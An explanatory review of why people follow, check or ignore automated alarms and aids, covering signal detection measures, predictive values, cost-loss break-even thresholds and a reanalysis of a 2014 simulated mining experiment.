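# Reward structure and implicit cost in decisions to rely on automated aids

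## Automated cues, their accuracy and the people who use them

An automated cue is a signal from a machine that a person may act on. Examples include smoke alarms, collision warnings in cars, sepsis alerts in hospital record systems and recommendations from AI models. People can follow a cue, check it against other information or ignore it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have measured these choices for decades, mostly in laboratory tasks that let them set how often the cue is wrong. People usually respond more to more accurate cues, but in some tasks they treat a good aid and a mediocre one alike. One explanation is that their choices also depend on the task's payoffs and on costs not stated in the instructions.

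People may respond to a more accurate alarm just as they did to a less accurate one, because their choice also depends on the consequences of answering or ignoring it. For example, a nurse is counting out medicines when a monitor down the corridor sounds. Its alarms are right about seven times in ten, but answering one means restarting the count. If the hospital buys a monitor whose alarms are right nine times in ten, the nurse may well carry on exactly as before. If the walk takes half a minute and a life may depend on it, going was already the sensible choice at seven in ten. If leaving would endanger the patient at hand, the nurse may stay under either monitor and hope that a colleague goes. Somebody who counted only the responses would conclude that the nurse had not noticed the improvement, even though the nurse might know both figures exactly.

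The reasons staff ignore alarms are harder to identify on real wards than on this invented one. A 2026 scoping review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, such as interruption and extra work. Staff came to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and sometimes switched them off. But many of those alarms were false or called for no action, so ignoring them may be a response to poor accuracy. Clinicians in the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described alerts about drug interactions and allergies that were "good to know" but often did not change what they did, which is closer to the puzzle.

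### From hit rate to predictive value

"Accuracy" covers several quantities, which can change in different directions. Signal detection theory, the standard way of describing a detector, distinguishes four outcomes. When the event is present, the cue either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). When the event is absent, the cue either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of events on which the cue sounds, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events on which it sounds. The base rate is how often the event occurs, which depends on the environment rather than the machine.

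Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines the first two rates into one measure of how well the device tells events from non-events:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With 90% hits and 10% false alarms, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and their difference, d′, is 2.56. A d′ of zero means the cue sounds as often without the event as with it.

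A designer can also move the threshold at which the cue sounds, which changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ much the same. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), gave student pilots a traffic display with a conflict alert. In their first experiment, the on-off version of the alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave false alarms for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. In the second, they lowered the threshold, and the alert caught 42 of 46 conflicts but gave false alarms for 16 of 34 harmless aircraft. Designers usually prefer a low threshold because they expect a miss to do more harm than a false alarm.

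None of these figures tells the pilot or the nurse how likely a sounding alarm is to be right. The positive predictive value does. Suppose that an event is present in 1 case of 5, and that the cue has the 90% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate from above. Of 1,000 cases, 200 contain the event, and the cue sounds on 180 of them. It also sounds on 80 of the 800 cases without the event. That makes 260 alarms, of which 180 are right:

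positive predictive value = 180 / (180 + 80) = 0.69

In general, with hit rate H, false alarm rate F and base rate b:

positive predictive value = H × b / [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

The negative predictive value is the probability that there is no event when the cue is silent. In the example, the cue is silent in 720 harmless cases and during 20 events, so the value is 720/740, or 0.97. A machine that catches 90% of events can thus be right almost every time it is silent, even though almost a third of its alarms are false.

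If the machine stays as it is and the event becomes rarer, the alarms get worse:

| Event present in | True alarms per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case of 2 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 case of 5 | 180 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 case of 20 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 1 case of 100 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

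If an event is rare enough, even an accurate alarm for it will be false most of the time it sounds. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that car collisions are so uncommon that even a collision alarm with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays while it ran without showing its alerts to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model had a hit rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 12.4%. Its predictive value, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis, was only 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. If sepsis had occurred in one stay of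 five, the same hit and false alarm rates would have given a predictive value of about 56%. Predictive value depends on the false alarm rate as well as the base rate. Sepsis was ten times rarer among patients under 34 than among those over 69, but the predictive value was higher in the younger group (22.9% against 13.7%) because its false alarm rate was under 1%.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that people who work with an alarm learn its predictive values roughly through experience, but not its hit and false alarm rates. That is plausible, because a person who answers an alarm usually finds out whether it was right, while working out the hit rate also requires counting the events the alarm missed. Two aids with nearly the same d′ can therefore feel quite different to use. At a base rate of 1 in 5, an aid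 with 67% hits and 3% false alarms has a positive predictive value of 0.85, while one with 91% hits and 15% false alarms has a value of 0.60.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to a cue. Compliance is acting when the cue sounds, and reliance is not acting while it is silent, as when the nurse keeps counting medicines instead of making extra rounds because no monitor has gone off. Someone who weighs the chances should base compliance on the cue's positive predictive value and reliance on its negative predictive value. In the worked example, a person could sensibly make no checks while the cue is silent and still want to double-check each alarm.

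The distinction grew out of Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students searched for a visual signal with the help of an on-off warning. They adjusted to the warning's validity, but less than they should have, and kept responding to warnings with no validity until the end of the experiment.

Papers use "reliance" and "compliance" in conflicting ways. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) uses "reliance" for agreeing with a computer that has spotted a tumour and "compliance" for agreeing that there is none, which reverses Meyer's usage. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) keeps Meyer's usage. Both report that aids that missed events impaired only one of these behaviours in a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, but they seem to disagree because the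 first calls it "compliance" and the second calls it "reliance".

Wickens and Colcombe treat compliance and reliance as states of mind, whereas Meyer defines them as behavior. In research on AI advice, "reliance" means adopting the system's advice of any kind, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). The phrase "reliance on silence" avoids this confusion and leaves "reliance" to mean dependence on an aid in general.

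### Belief, trust and behaviour

A person's belief about a cue's accuracy is an estimate, such as "seven of ten alarms are right", that researchers can check against the cue's record. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Behaviour is what the person does when the cue sounds or stays silent. Many papers use one of the three as a stand-in for another, but the evidence gives little support for this.

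Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of an aid. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from only six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied an aid's reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use, so a researcher who collected only ratings would overstate how much people's use had changed.

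Changing what people expect of an aid does not reliably change their behaviour. Schuler describes a 2016 experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave participants in a simulated warehouse an aid that was right 75% of the time. Beforehand, they told some participants its true reliability and gave others a figure that was too high or too low. With practice, participants complied more with the aid's alerts and relied more on its silence, but what they had been told beforehand affected neither.

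People can also use a source they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated AI systems below human experts on competence but turned to them more often. One called AI "terrible at math"; another remark was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The paper attributes this to easy access, anonymity and the social cost of asking a person. Interviews cannot show how much each factor mattered, but none of them concerns how often the AI is right.

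People sometimes rely on an aid regardless of its accuracy simply because they have no way to learn how accurate it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, a difference that was not reliable. Unlike the nurse with the two monitors, participants without feedback had no chance to weigh accuracy against anything else. Only an experiment that gives feedback or measures belief directly can distinguish these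 two cases.

### Two forms of indifference

A person is indifferent to accuracy if their behaviour stays the same when the cue's accuracy changes. Establishing this requires comparing their responses to different aids, or to one aid over different periods, so a single response rate is not enough. Manzey and colleagues describe extreme responding, in which a person answers all of an aid's alarms or none of them. An extreme responder can still be highly sensitive to accuracy, for example by answering every alarm from a good system and none from a bad one.

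In one form of indifference, people follow nearly every cue, whether the aid is good or mediocre, because they lose little by doing so. In the experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, for example, participants answered about 97% of the cues on average, with little difference between four aids whose hit and false alarm rates varied widely.

In the other form, people ignore nearly every cue, even a reliable one, because following it is burdensome. Evidence that people follow cues when doing so is easy does not carry over to this case. Finding that people ignore an alarm that is usually false is not enough either, since the alarm's inaccuracy would explain their behavior. A researcher would have to make the alarm more accurate, confirm that people had noticed the improvement, and find that they still did not respond.

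People generally follow an aid more when it is more accurate. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (Schuler and Yang, 2022) pooled 68 data points from eight research reports in which people did two tasks at once and followed the aid without checking it. When the positive predictive value was 10 percentage points higher, compliance was about 8 points higher, and reliance on the aid's silence tracked the negative predictive value about as closely. When people are indifferent to an aid's accuracy, the explanation should therefore be sought in the particular task.

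Stated payoffs, the points, money or penalties that the instructions attach to each outcome, partly explain whether people rely on an automated cue. The rest of the explanation may lie in implicit costs of following or checking the cue, such as lost time, effort or blame, that the instructions or stated payoffs leave out. Together, the payoffs and implicit costs determine a break-even probability, the predictive value above which following a cue has a higher expected payoff than ignoring it. If two aids fall on the same side of this threshold, the best response to their cues is the same, even if one aid is far more accurate.

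## When payoffs make a cue's accuracy irrelevant

Suppose that a cue has sounded and a person must decide whether to act on it. Acting earns a gain G if the cue is right and costs a penalty K if it is wrong. Either way it takes time or effort worth T, while doing nothing earns nothing. If the cue's positive predictive value is p, acting pays on average

p × G − (1 − p) × K − T

which is more than zero when

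p > (K + T) / (G + K)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, a line that does not move when the cue's accuracy changes. For example, let a correct response earn 10 points and a wrong one cost 5, and compare two alarms that are right 70% and 90% of the time, like the nurse's two monitors:

| Effort of answering (T) | Break-even probability | Alarm right 70% of the time | Alarm right 90% of the time |
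|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.40 | answer | answer |
| 8 points | 0.87 | ignore | answer |
| 9.5 points | 0.97 | ignore | ignore |
| 10 points | 1.00 | ignore | ignore |

Replacing the worse alarm with the better one changes the best response only if the effort of answering is equivalent to losing between 5.5 and 8.5 points. Below that range both alarms are worth answering, and above it neither is. If the effort is at least as great as the gain from answering, even a perfect alarm is not worth answering.

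The table also shows how an implicit cost can make people seem insensitive to accuracy. A researcher who knew only the stated points would calculate a break-even probability of 5/15, or 0.33, and expect participants to answer both alarms. Participants who privately valued their effort at 9.5 points would ignore both.

Doing nothing is rarely free, since a missed event usually costs something too. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the general rule, which compares the average payoffs of acting and not acting across all four outcomes of signal detection theory. Solved for the predictive value, it becomes

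p > (correct rejection − false alarm) / [(correct rejection − false alarm) + (hit − miss)]

where each name stands for the payoff of that outcome. The numerator is what a person loses by answering a false alarm instead of leaving it alone. The other bracket is what they gain by answering a true one. If a miss costs 30 points in the example above and the effort is worth 1, the break-even probability drops from 0.40 to 6/45, or 0.13.

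The break-even probability also changes if people can look before they commit themselves. It becomes T/G, because looking removes the penalty for a wrong response and leaves only the time it takes. In the simulated mining task of Zuniga and colleagues, a true alarm was worth 100 points and people lost about 3 points for each second away from the main job, so looking lost them little compared with what they could gain.

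### Protection costs and losses

Weather forecasters use a version with only two quantities. Protecting oneself costs C, whether or not the bad weather comes. Failing to protect oneself costs L if it does come. Someone who protects pays C for certain, and someone who does not pays p × L on average, so protection pays when

p > C / L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, running to the hillside costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep at $200 each, the loss is $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf at least 10% likely, and the villagers should run even if nearly nine cries in ten turn out to be false. In the fable they stop running when about 67% of the cries have been false. (Roulston and Smith call this share the "false alarm rate", but it is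 one minus the positive predictive value.)

The villagers' refusal could still be sensible if running to a cry cost them more than Roulston and Smith allow for. If one cry in three were true, each run would have to cost $200, over three times the estimate. Assuming a large enough implicit cost can always make a choice look sensible after the fact, so the size of the cost needs independent evidence.

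Roulston and Smith also worked out when a forecaster should warn if people don't follow the cost-loss rule and instead comply less as false warnings increase. In their simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, instead of close to zero. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the cost-loss rule alone.

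L should include only the loss that protection can prevent. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, separate out the damage that protection cannot prevent, because it is the same whatever the person does. If a nurse who answers an alarm can prevent only half the harm, the break-even probability doubles.

### One cue, three zones

A person can also take precautions when the cue is silent. In the previous section's example, events occur in 1 of 5 cases, and the cue has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The probability of an event is therefore 0.69 when the cue sounds and 0.027 when it is silent. If an unprotected event costs 20, protection is worthwhile when it costs less than 20 times that probability, which is about 13.85 when the cue sounds and 0.54 when it is silent.

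These two figures mark off three zones. If protection costs less than 0.54, the best policy is to protect in every case. If it costs between 0.54 and 13.85, the best policy is to follow the cue. If it costs more than 13.85, the best policy is never to protect. The cue sounds in 26% of cases and misses an event in 2%, so following it costs 0.26 × C + 0.02 × 20 per case:

| Cost of protecting | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the cue | Best policy | Value of the cue per case |
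|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.50 | always protect | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.92 | follow | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.44 | follow | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.70 | follow | 2.30 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | follow | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15.00 | 4.00 | 4.30 | never protect | 0 |

A person who always protects and a person who follows the cue both act on every alarm. They behave differently only when there is no alarm. A researcher who records only responses to alarms therefore cannot tell whether someone is using the cue or would have acted without it.

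Doctors know the same three zones from *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which holds the costs fixed and varies the probability of disease before any test. If the disease is unlikely enough, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and if it is likely enough, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result decides whether to treat. With a protection cost of 5 and a loss of 20, the cue in the example is useful at base rates from about 3.6% to 75%. Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range where testing is worthwhile.

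The outer zones exist in practice. The European weather centre ECMWF compared acting on its single high-resolution forecast with acting only on how often an event usually occurs. The forecast had no value for users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios.

### The value of a better cue

The last column of the table comes from a formula in Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, an economic experiment on what people will pay for warnings. They set the loss at $20 and the cost of protection at $5, so the break-even probability was 0.25. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a cue with hit rate H and false alarm rate F, at base rate b, is worth

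value = min(C, b × L) − [b × H + (1 − b) × F] × C − b × (1 − H) × L

or zero, if this comes out negative. The first term is the cost of the better policy without a cue, which is either always to protect or never to do so. The second is the cost of protecting at every alarm, and the third is the loss from events that the cue misses. At a protection cost of 5, the sum is 4 − 1.30 − 0.40 = 2.30. At 15, it is 4 − 3.90 − 0.40 = −0.30. The cue is then worth nothing, because a person can always disregard it.

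Zhu and colleagues note that a cue is worth most when C/L equals the base rate. A person without a cue then has no reason to prefer either protecting or not protecting. In the example, this happens at a cost of 4, where the cue saves 2.56 and a perfect cue would save 3.20.

If the cue improves to 95% hits and 5% false alarms, its positive predictive value rises from 0.69 to 0.83. At a protection cost of 5, the best response to an alarm does not change, but the cue's value rises from 2.30 to 2.65 per case. Over 1,000 cases, the better cue gives 40 fewer false alarms, which saves 200 in needless protection, and catches 10 more events, which saves 150 after paying for protection. Someone who responds to both cues in the same way should still be willing to pay up to 0.35 per case for the better one.

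Indifference in action is therefore different from indifference in value. Inside the middle zone, a person may respond to every alarm from either cue and still have good reason to prefer the accurate one. If a researcher asks such people which aid they trust or would pay for, they can give different answers for the two aids without contradicting their behaviour. (Ugarov and colleagues' subjects overpaid for poor signals and underpaid for good ones.)

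In the outer zones, accuracy can be irrelevant in both senses. At a protection cost of 18, for example, neither the original nor the improved cue has any value. But the zones themselves depend on accuracy. The improvement widens the middle zone from 0.54–13.85 to 0.26–16.52, so at a cost of 15 the best policy switches from ignoring the cue to following it. A perfect cue would extend the middle zone to every cost from 0 to 20. Ignoring the cue is therefore the best policy at every level of accuracy only if acting costs at least as much as the loss it prevents, whereas ignoring both the original and the improved cue is best at any cost below 0.26 or above 16.52.

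### Information too weak to change a decision

A cue that never changes what a person does cannot improve their results. If a person has a limited number of options, each option is best over a range of beliefs, so someone whose belief lies well inside one range gains nothing from information that shifts it only a little. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this general lesson in economics to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz.

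In the example, a person without a cue puts the probability of an event at 0.20. Protection costs 5 and the break-even probability is 0.25, so they do not protect. Suppose they then get a cue with 55% hits and 45% false alarms. When it sounds, the probability rises only to 0.23, which is still too low to act on, so the cue is worth nothing. If the hit rate is x and the false alarm rate is 1 − x, the cue's value stays at zero until x reaches 57%, then grows by 0.07 for each percentage point. A manufacturer could therefore improve an alarm from 50% to 56% without giving anyone in this position a reason to use it.

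This pattern reverses the usual one in economics, in which the first units of a good are worth the most. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that if a little information is worth nothing, any useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that the original theorem applies to a limited number of possible states and signals, and extends it to more general cases. An on-off alarm for a single event has only two states and two signals, so it falls within the original limit.

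Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. A small amount can come as a slight hint in every case or as a rare message that removes all doubt. Suppose that a cue catches only 1% of events but never gives a false alarm. By a standard measure, the average reduction in uncertainty, it carries about as much information as the cue with 55% hits and 45% false alarms, just under 0.005 bits per case. But its alarms are always right, so a person should act on them, and it is worth 0.03 per case while the other cue is worth nothing. Whitmeyer proves that even a tiny amount of information has value if it comes in the most useful form. For alarms, this means that d′ or an overall percentage correct is a poor guide to whether an improvement will change behaviour, since it will do so only if it moves a predictive value across the break-even line.

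### Flat payoffs

Even when a change in accuracy changes the best policy, a person may lose very little by keeping the old one. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) examines this problem for experiments in which people judge uncertain signals for small rewards. Each participant estimates how likely an event is and acts if the likelihood exceeds a cutoff. The best cutoff is the break-even probability. A person who uses a different cutoff makes different choices only when the likelihood falls between the two, and for cases near the best cutoff, acting and not acting pay almost the same.

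If all likelihoods are equally common, the average loss grows with the square of the error in the cutoff. In one of their examples, a correct answer earns one cent and a wrong one nothing, so the best cutoff is 0.5 and earns 0.75 cents per trial. A cutoff of 0.25 or 0.75, which is a gross error, still earns 0.69 cents, about 8% less. Even a subject who picked a new cutoff at random on every trial would lose no more than 12%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes the loss in money ten times larger but doesn't change the percentage.

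The 8% makes the incentive look weaker than it is, because a subject who flipped a coin would already earn half a cent. Careful judgement can add only a quarter of a cent to that, and the bad cutoff loses a quarter of that gain. Winterfeldt and Edwards recognise the problem and suggest measuring losses against what a subject can gain by attending to the signal. They also show that lopsided payoffs often let people do well without looking at the signal, by always choosing the response with the better payoffs.

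Ignoring alarms can still be costly despite this flatness. If all alarms from a device look alike and the person has no other information, there is no range of close calls, and each ignored alarm costs the same amount on average. In the running example, that amount is 8.85 at a protection cost of 5, so ignoring even one alarm in ten is expensive. At a protection cost of 13, it is only 0.85. The choice of policy therefore matters much more in the middle of a zone than near its edge.

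Whether flat payoffs cause people to stop adjusting is harder to establish. Winterfeldt and Edwards wrote that they could not cite a series of experiments showing the effect, because most experiments had not separated the payoffs from the difficulty of the judgement. Some later evidence comes from monkeys that made visual choices for unequal rewards. *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* describes a model in which the animals stop adjusting once the reward is good enough, and the model reproduced reasonably well where their adjustments ended. It implies that a sharper peak in the payoffs should bring behaviour closer to the best policy, but this is a prediction for future tasks.

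### Can indifference to accuracy be rational?

The argument that a sensible person may treat a good aid and a mediocre one alike has five premises:

1. The person can only act or not act on the cue.
2. The person knows how accurate each aid is.
3. The person wants the highest average payoff, with all costs counted.
4. Acting on a cue teaches the person nothing worth knowing about it.
5. The predictive values of both aids fall on the same side of the break-even line.

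If all five premises hold, the same response is best for both aids. Anyone who has measured the payoffs, including the implicit ones, can calculate whether the predictive values fall on the same side. The other premises are assumptions about people and their tasks, and each can be false.

A cue's accuracy can matter again if the person has a third option. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat reliance as a choice between two options for simplicity, but note that it is often a matter of degree. Suppose that protection costs 5 and that the person can first check whether an alarm is true, at a cost of 1. With the original cue, 31% of alarms are false, so a check saves an average of 1.54 in needless protection, which is more than it costs. With the improved cue, only 17% are false and a check saves 0.87, so the person should protect at once. Because the person should react to every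 alarm from either cue, a researcher who counted checking and protecting as the same response would wrongly report that accuracy made no difference.

People also have their own information. A nurse may have seen the patient a minute ago, and a driver can look at the road. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, treat the person and the aid as two detectors whose evidence the person must combine. The weight the aid deserves then depends on its accuracy, even if an alarm by itself would always justify action. At a break-even probability of 0.25, the person's own evidence must favour "no event" by a factor of 6.75 to overrule an alarm from the original cue, and by a factor of 14.25 for the improved cue. A person with good evidence should therefore overrule the better alarm less often. Ignoring the aid's accuracy remains the best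 policy only if the person's own evidence never gets that strong, as in experiments that hide the event until the participant responds to the alarm.

Meyer and Kuchar calculate that combining a person with an aid often adds little to what the better of the two could achieve alone. If the person gives the aid too much or too little weight, the pair can do much worse than that.

A cue may also have more than two outputs. If it displays a probability, each person can act at their own break-even point, so the cue is useful at more combinations of cost and loss. Zhu and colleagues compared single forecasts with probabilities derived from a set of 14 slightly different forecasts. The set had value over a wider range of cost-loss ratios, and for forecasts five or more days ahead, virtually all users would have done better with it. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan makes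 the same point about medical tests. Treating a graded result as a plain yes or no makes the range in which testing is worthwhile look narrower than it is.

How precisely a person needs to know a cue's predictive value depends on how far that value is from the break-even probability. Suppose someone has seen ten alarms from the cue with a predictive value of 0.69 and judges it by the share that were correct. If the break-even probability is 0.25, the chance that the sample will mislead them into ignoring the cue is about 0.2%. If it is 0.65, the chance is about 37%. A rough idea of accuracy is enough when the payoffs are lopsided, but near the break-even point people need a long record, and someone who seems indifferent may just be unsure how accurate the cue is.

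The record can also go out of date. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions that a forecast's actual value can fall below its potential value if conditions change or if users chose their decision threshold from too small a sample. For example, someone who moves to a ward where the event is rarer may still use the predictive value from their old ward.

People may also dislike not knowing a probability, which economists call ambiguity aversion. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* shows that this shifts the zones in a direction that depends on what people would do without the test. When the probability of disease is uncertain, ambiguity aversion makes a test more attractive to people who would otherwise go untreated and less attractive to those who would otherwise accept treatment.

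Many people will accept a lower average payoff to avoid a large loss, and this moves the break-even line. Ugarov and colleagues calculate that, with $20 at risk and protection at $5, a person with a fairly strong aversion to risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2) would start protecting at a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.25. In the running example, the same person, starting with $30, should follow the cue when protection costs between about $1.54 and $17.42, compared with $0.54 to $13.85 for a risk-neutral person. Both should follow the cue at a cost of $5, but only the risk-averse person should at $15.

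In *Risk Preferences*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) reach a similar result for medicine. Effective treatment rules out the worst outcome, an untreated illness, so risk aversion lowers the probability of illness at which patients should accept a test or treatment. In the laboratory experiment *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, participants accepted treatment at an average probability of 29.3%, well below the risk-neutral threshold of 50%. The average participant should thus follow a cue with a predictive value of 0.4, although the stated payoffs imply that they should ignore it.

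The direction reverses if following the cue is the dangerous choice. A nurse who must leave an unstable patient to answer an alarm may demand more certainty the more they fear a disaster. Indifference to accuracy can still be rational, because a risk-averse person also has a break-even line and two aids can fall on the same side of it. But a researcher cannot locate that line from points or money alone.

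Risk aversion can also reduce the value of a warning. Ugarov and colleagues prove that when the base rate is above C/L, a risk-averse person should pay less for a signal than a risk-neutral person should. The risk-averse person would protect without any signal, and following an imperfect one means going unprotected whenever it gives no warning.

The break-even rule considers only the payoff from the current alarm. If people find out whether an alarm was right only by answering it, answering also gives them information about the aid. At the earlier protection cost of 15, a person should ignore the original cue but follow the improved one. Suppose the manufacturer may have installed the improvement without telling anyone. Answering 100 alarms as a trial costs about 115 on average if the cue has not changed, and it will usually show whether the alarms are right 69% or 83% of the time. If the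 cue has improved, following it saves about 3,500 over the next 10,000 cases, so even a one-in-ten chance of an improvement would justify the trial.

The trial is pointless if the person learns the truth anyway, as people do with a storm warning, or if they will use the aid only a few more times. Otherwise the premise fails differently for the two forms of indifference. People who answer every alarm keep seeing how often it is right and can notice if it gets worse, but people who ignore every alarm may never discover that it has improved, so they can go on ignoring it after that has stopped being sensible.

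## The 2014 mining-game experiment

The explanation that attributes indifference to rewards and unstated costs comes from a short 2014 conference paper by Zuniga and colleagues. They asked which features of an imperfect alarm people respond to. They built four alarms with different trade-offs between missed events and false alarms, and gave each to a separate group of students. All four groups responded nearly every time their alarm sounded.

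### The game and its alarms

Sixty undergraduates at George Mason University ran a simulated mine for course credit, trying to collect as many minerals as possible. Their main task was to operate a drill by keeping the mouse pointer inside a moving box, which earned 3 minerals a second. A second, hidden window showed a cart as a box that turned from blue to red when the cart was ready to go. Pressing the space bar earned 100 extra minerals if the cart was red but lost 50 if it was still blue.

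Participants could see only one window at a time. They clicked a button in a corner of the screen to look at the cart and clicked again to return to the drill. They had to open the cart's window before responding to it. The penalty of 50 was meant to make them look at the colour before pressing.

A chime told them when the cart was ready, though not always correctly. The four alarms had these hit and false alarm rates:

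- 91% hits and 15% false alarms (called 91/15 below)
- 85% hits and 10% false alarms (85/10)
- 75% hits and 5% false alarms (75/5)
- 67% hits and 3% false alarms (67/3)

Zuniga and colleagues chose these pairs so that every alarm would have a sensitivity, d′, of 2.32. One table in the paper lists the first hit rate as 97%, which must be an error. With 15% false alarms, a 97% hit rate gives a d′ of 2.92, while 91% gives 2.38, close to the values for the other three alarms.

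Each participant worked with one alarm throughout the main session. Beforehand, the experimenters showed everyone one hit, one false alarm and one miss, then gave them three minutes of practice with an alarm that had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. This practice alarm was less sensitive (d′ of about 1.37) than any of the four used in the main session.

### What the participants did

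Zuniga and colleagues counted how often participants checked the cart after an alarm, checked it without one, and ignored an alarm. They also timed how quickly participants clicked after the chime. For each measure, they had predicted what would happen if people were sensitive to hits, false alarms, misses or simply the number of alarms. For example, people put off by false alarms should ignore more alarms when false ones are common, and people worried about misses should make more unprompted checks when the alarm misses more carts.

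Neither pattern appeared. Participants answered 96.8% of alarms overall. The group averages were 99% for 91/15, 94% for 85/10, 95% for 75/5 and 99% for 67/3. The groups did not differ significantly in ignored alarms, reaction time or unprompted checks.

The groups did differ in the number of prompted checks, which was higher where the alarm sounded more often. The difference was large, with the type of alarm accounting for about half of the variation between participants. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that participants were paying attention only to how often the alarm sounded. But people who answer nearly every alarm will make more prompted checks whenever there are more alarms, whatever they are paying attention to. Hits, false alarms and total alarms also rose together across the four groups, so the number of prompted checks cannot show whether participants were paying attention to hits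 or to alarms in general. Support for the conclusion therefore has to come from the measures that showed no difference.

### A simple reward and a "non-explicit" cost

Zuniga and colleagues attribute the result to "a simple reward structure and a non-explicit cost of trusting the automation". The reward structure was simple in that a ready cart earned 100 minerals regardless of what led the participant to check it. The alarms were right more often than not, so participants who waited for them kept earning minerals. A computer model that learned only from these rewards made about as many prompted checks as the students did.

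In their discussion, Zuniga and colleagues argue that participants faced little implicit cost. In their view, a false alarm carried no significant penalty and switching windows had no tangible cost, so the alarm's mistakes gave people no reason to change what they did. Checking did reduce earnings slightly, because the drill earned nothing in the meantime, but the instructions never presented this loss as a cost of following the alarm.

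### The payoffs recalculated

How small it was can be estimated with the break-even rule. For people who can look first, as here, that is the cost of a check divided by the value of a ready cart. The paper gives neither the length of a check nor the base rate. Suppose that a check takes 2 seconds, which costs 6 minerals of drilling, and that the cart is ready on 1 occasion in 5. The break-even probability is then 6/100, or 6%, and the four alarms compare as follows:

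| Alarm | Alarms per 100 occasions | Share of alarms that are right | Average gain from answering one alarm | Gain per 100 occasions from answering all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91/15 | 30 | 60% | 54 | 1,639 |
| 85/10 | 25 | 68% | 62 | 1,550 |
| 75/5 | 19 | 79% | 73 | 1,386 |
| 67/3 | 16 | 85% | 79 | 1,245 |

Even the alarm that was wrong most often was right ten times as often as it had to be for answering it to be worthwhile. A participant who knew these figures and wanted the most minerals would therefore have answered every alarm in every group. The incentive to do so was sizable, since ignoring a single alarm meant losing 54 to 79 minerals on average, which took 18 to 26 seconds of faultless drilling to earn back.

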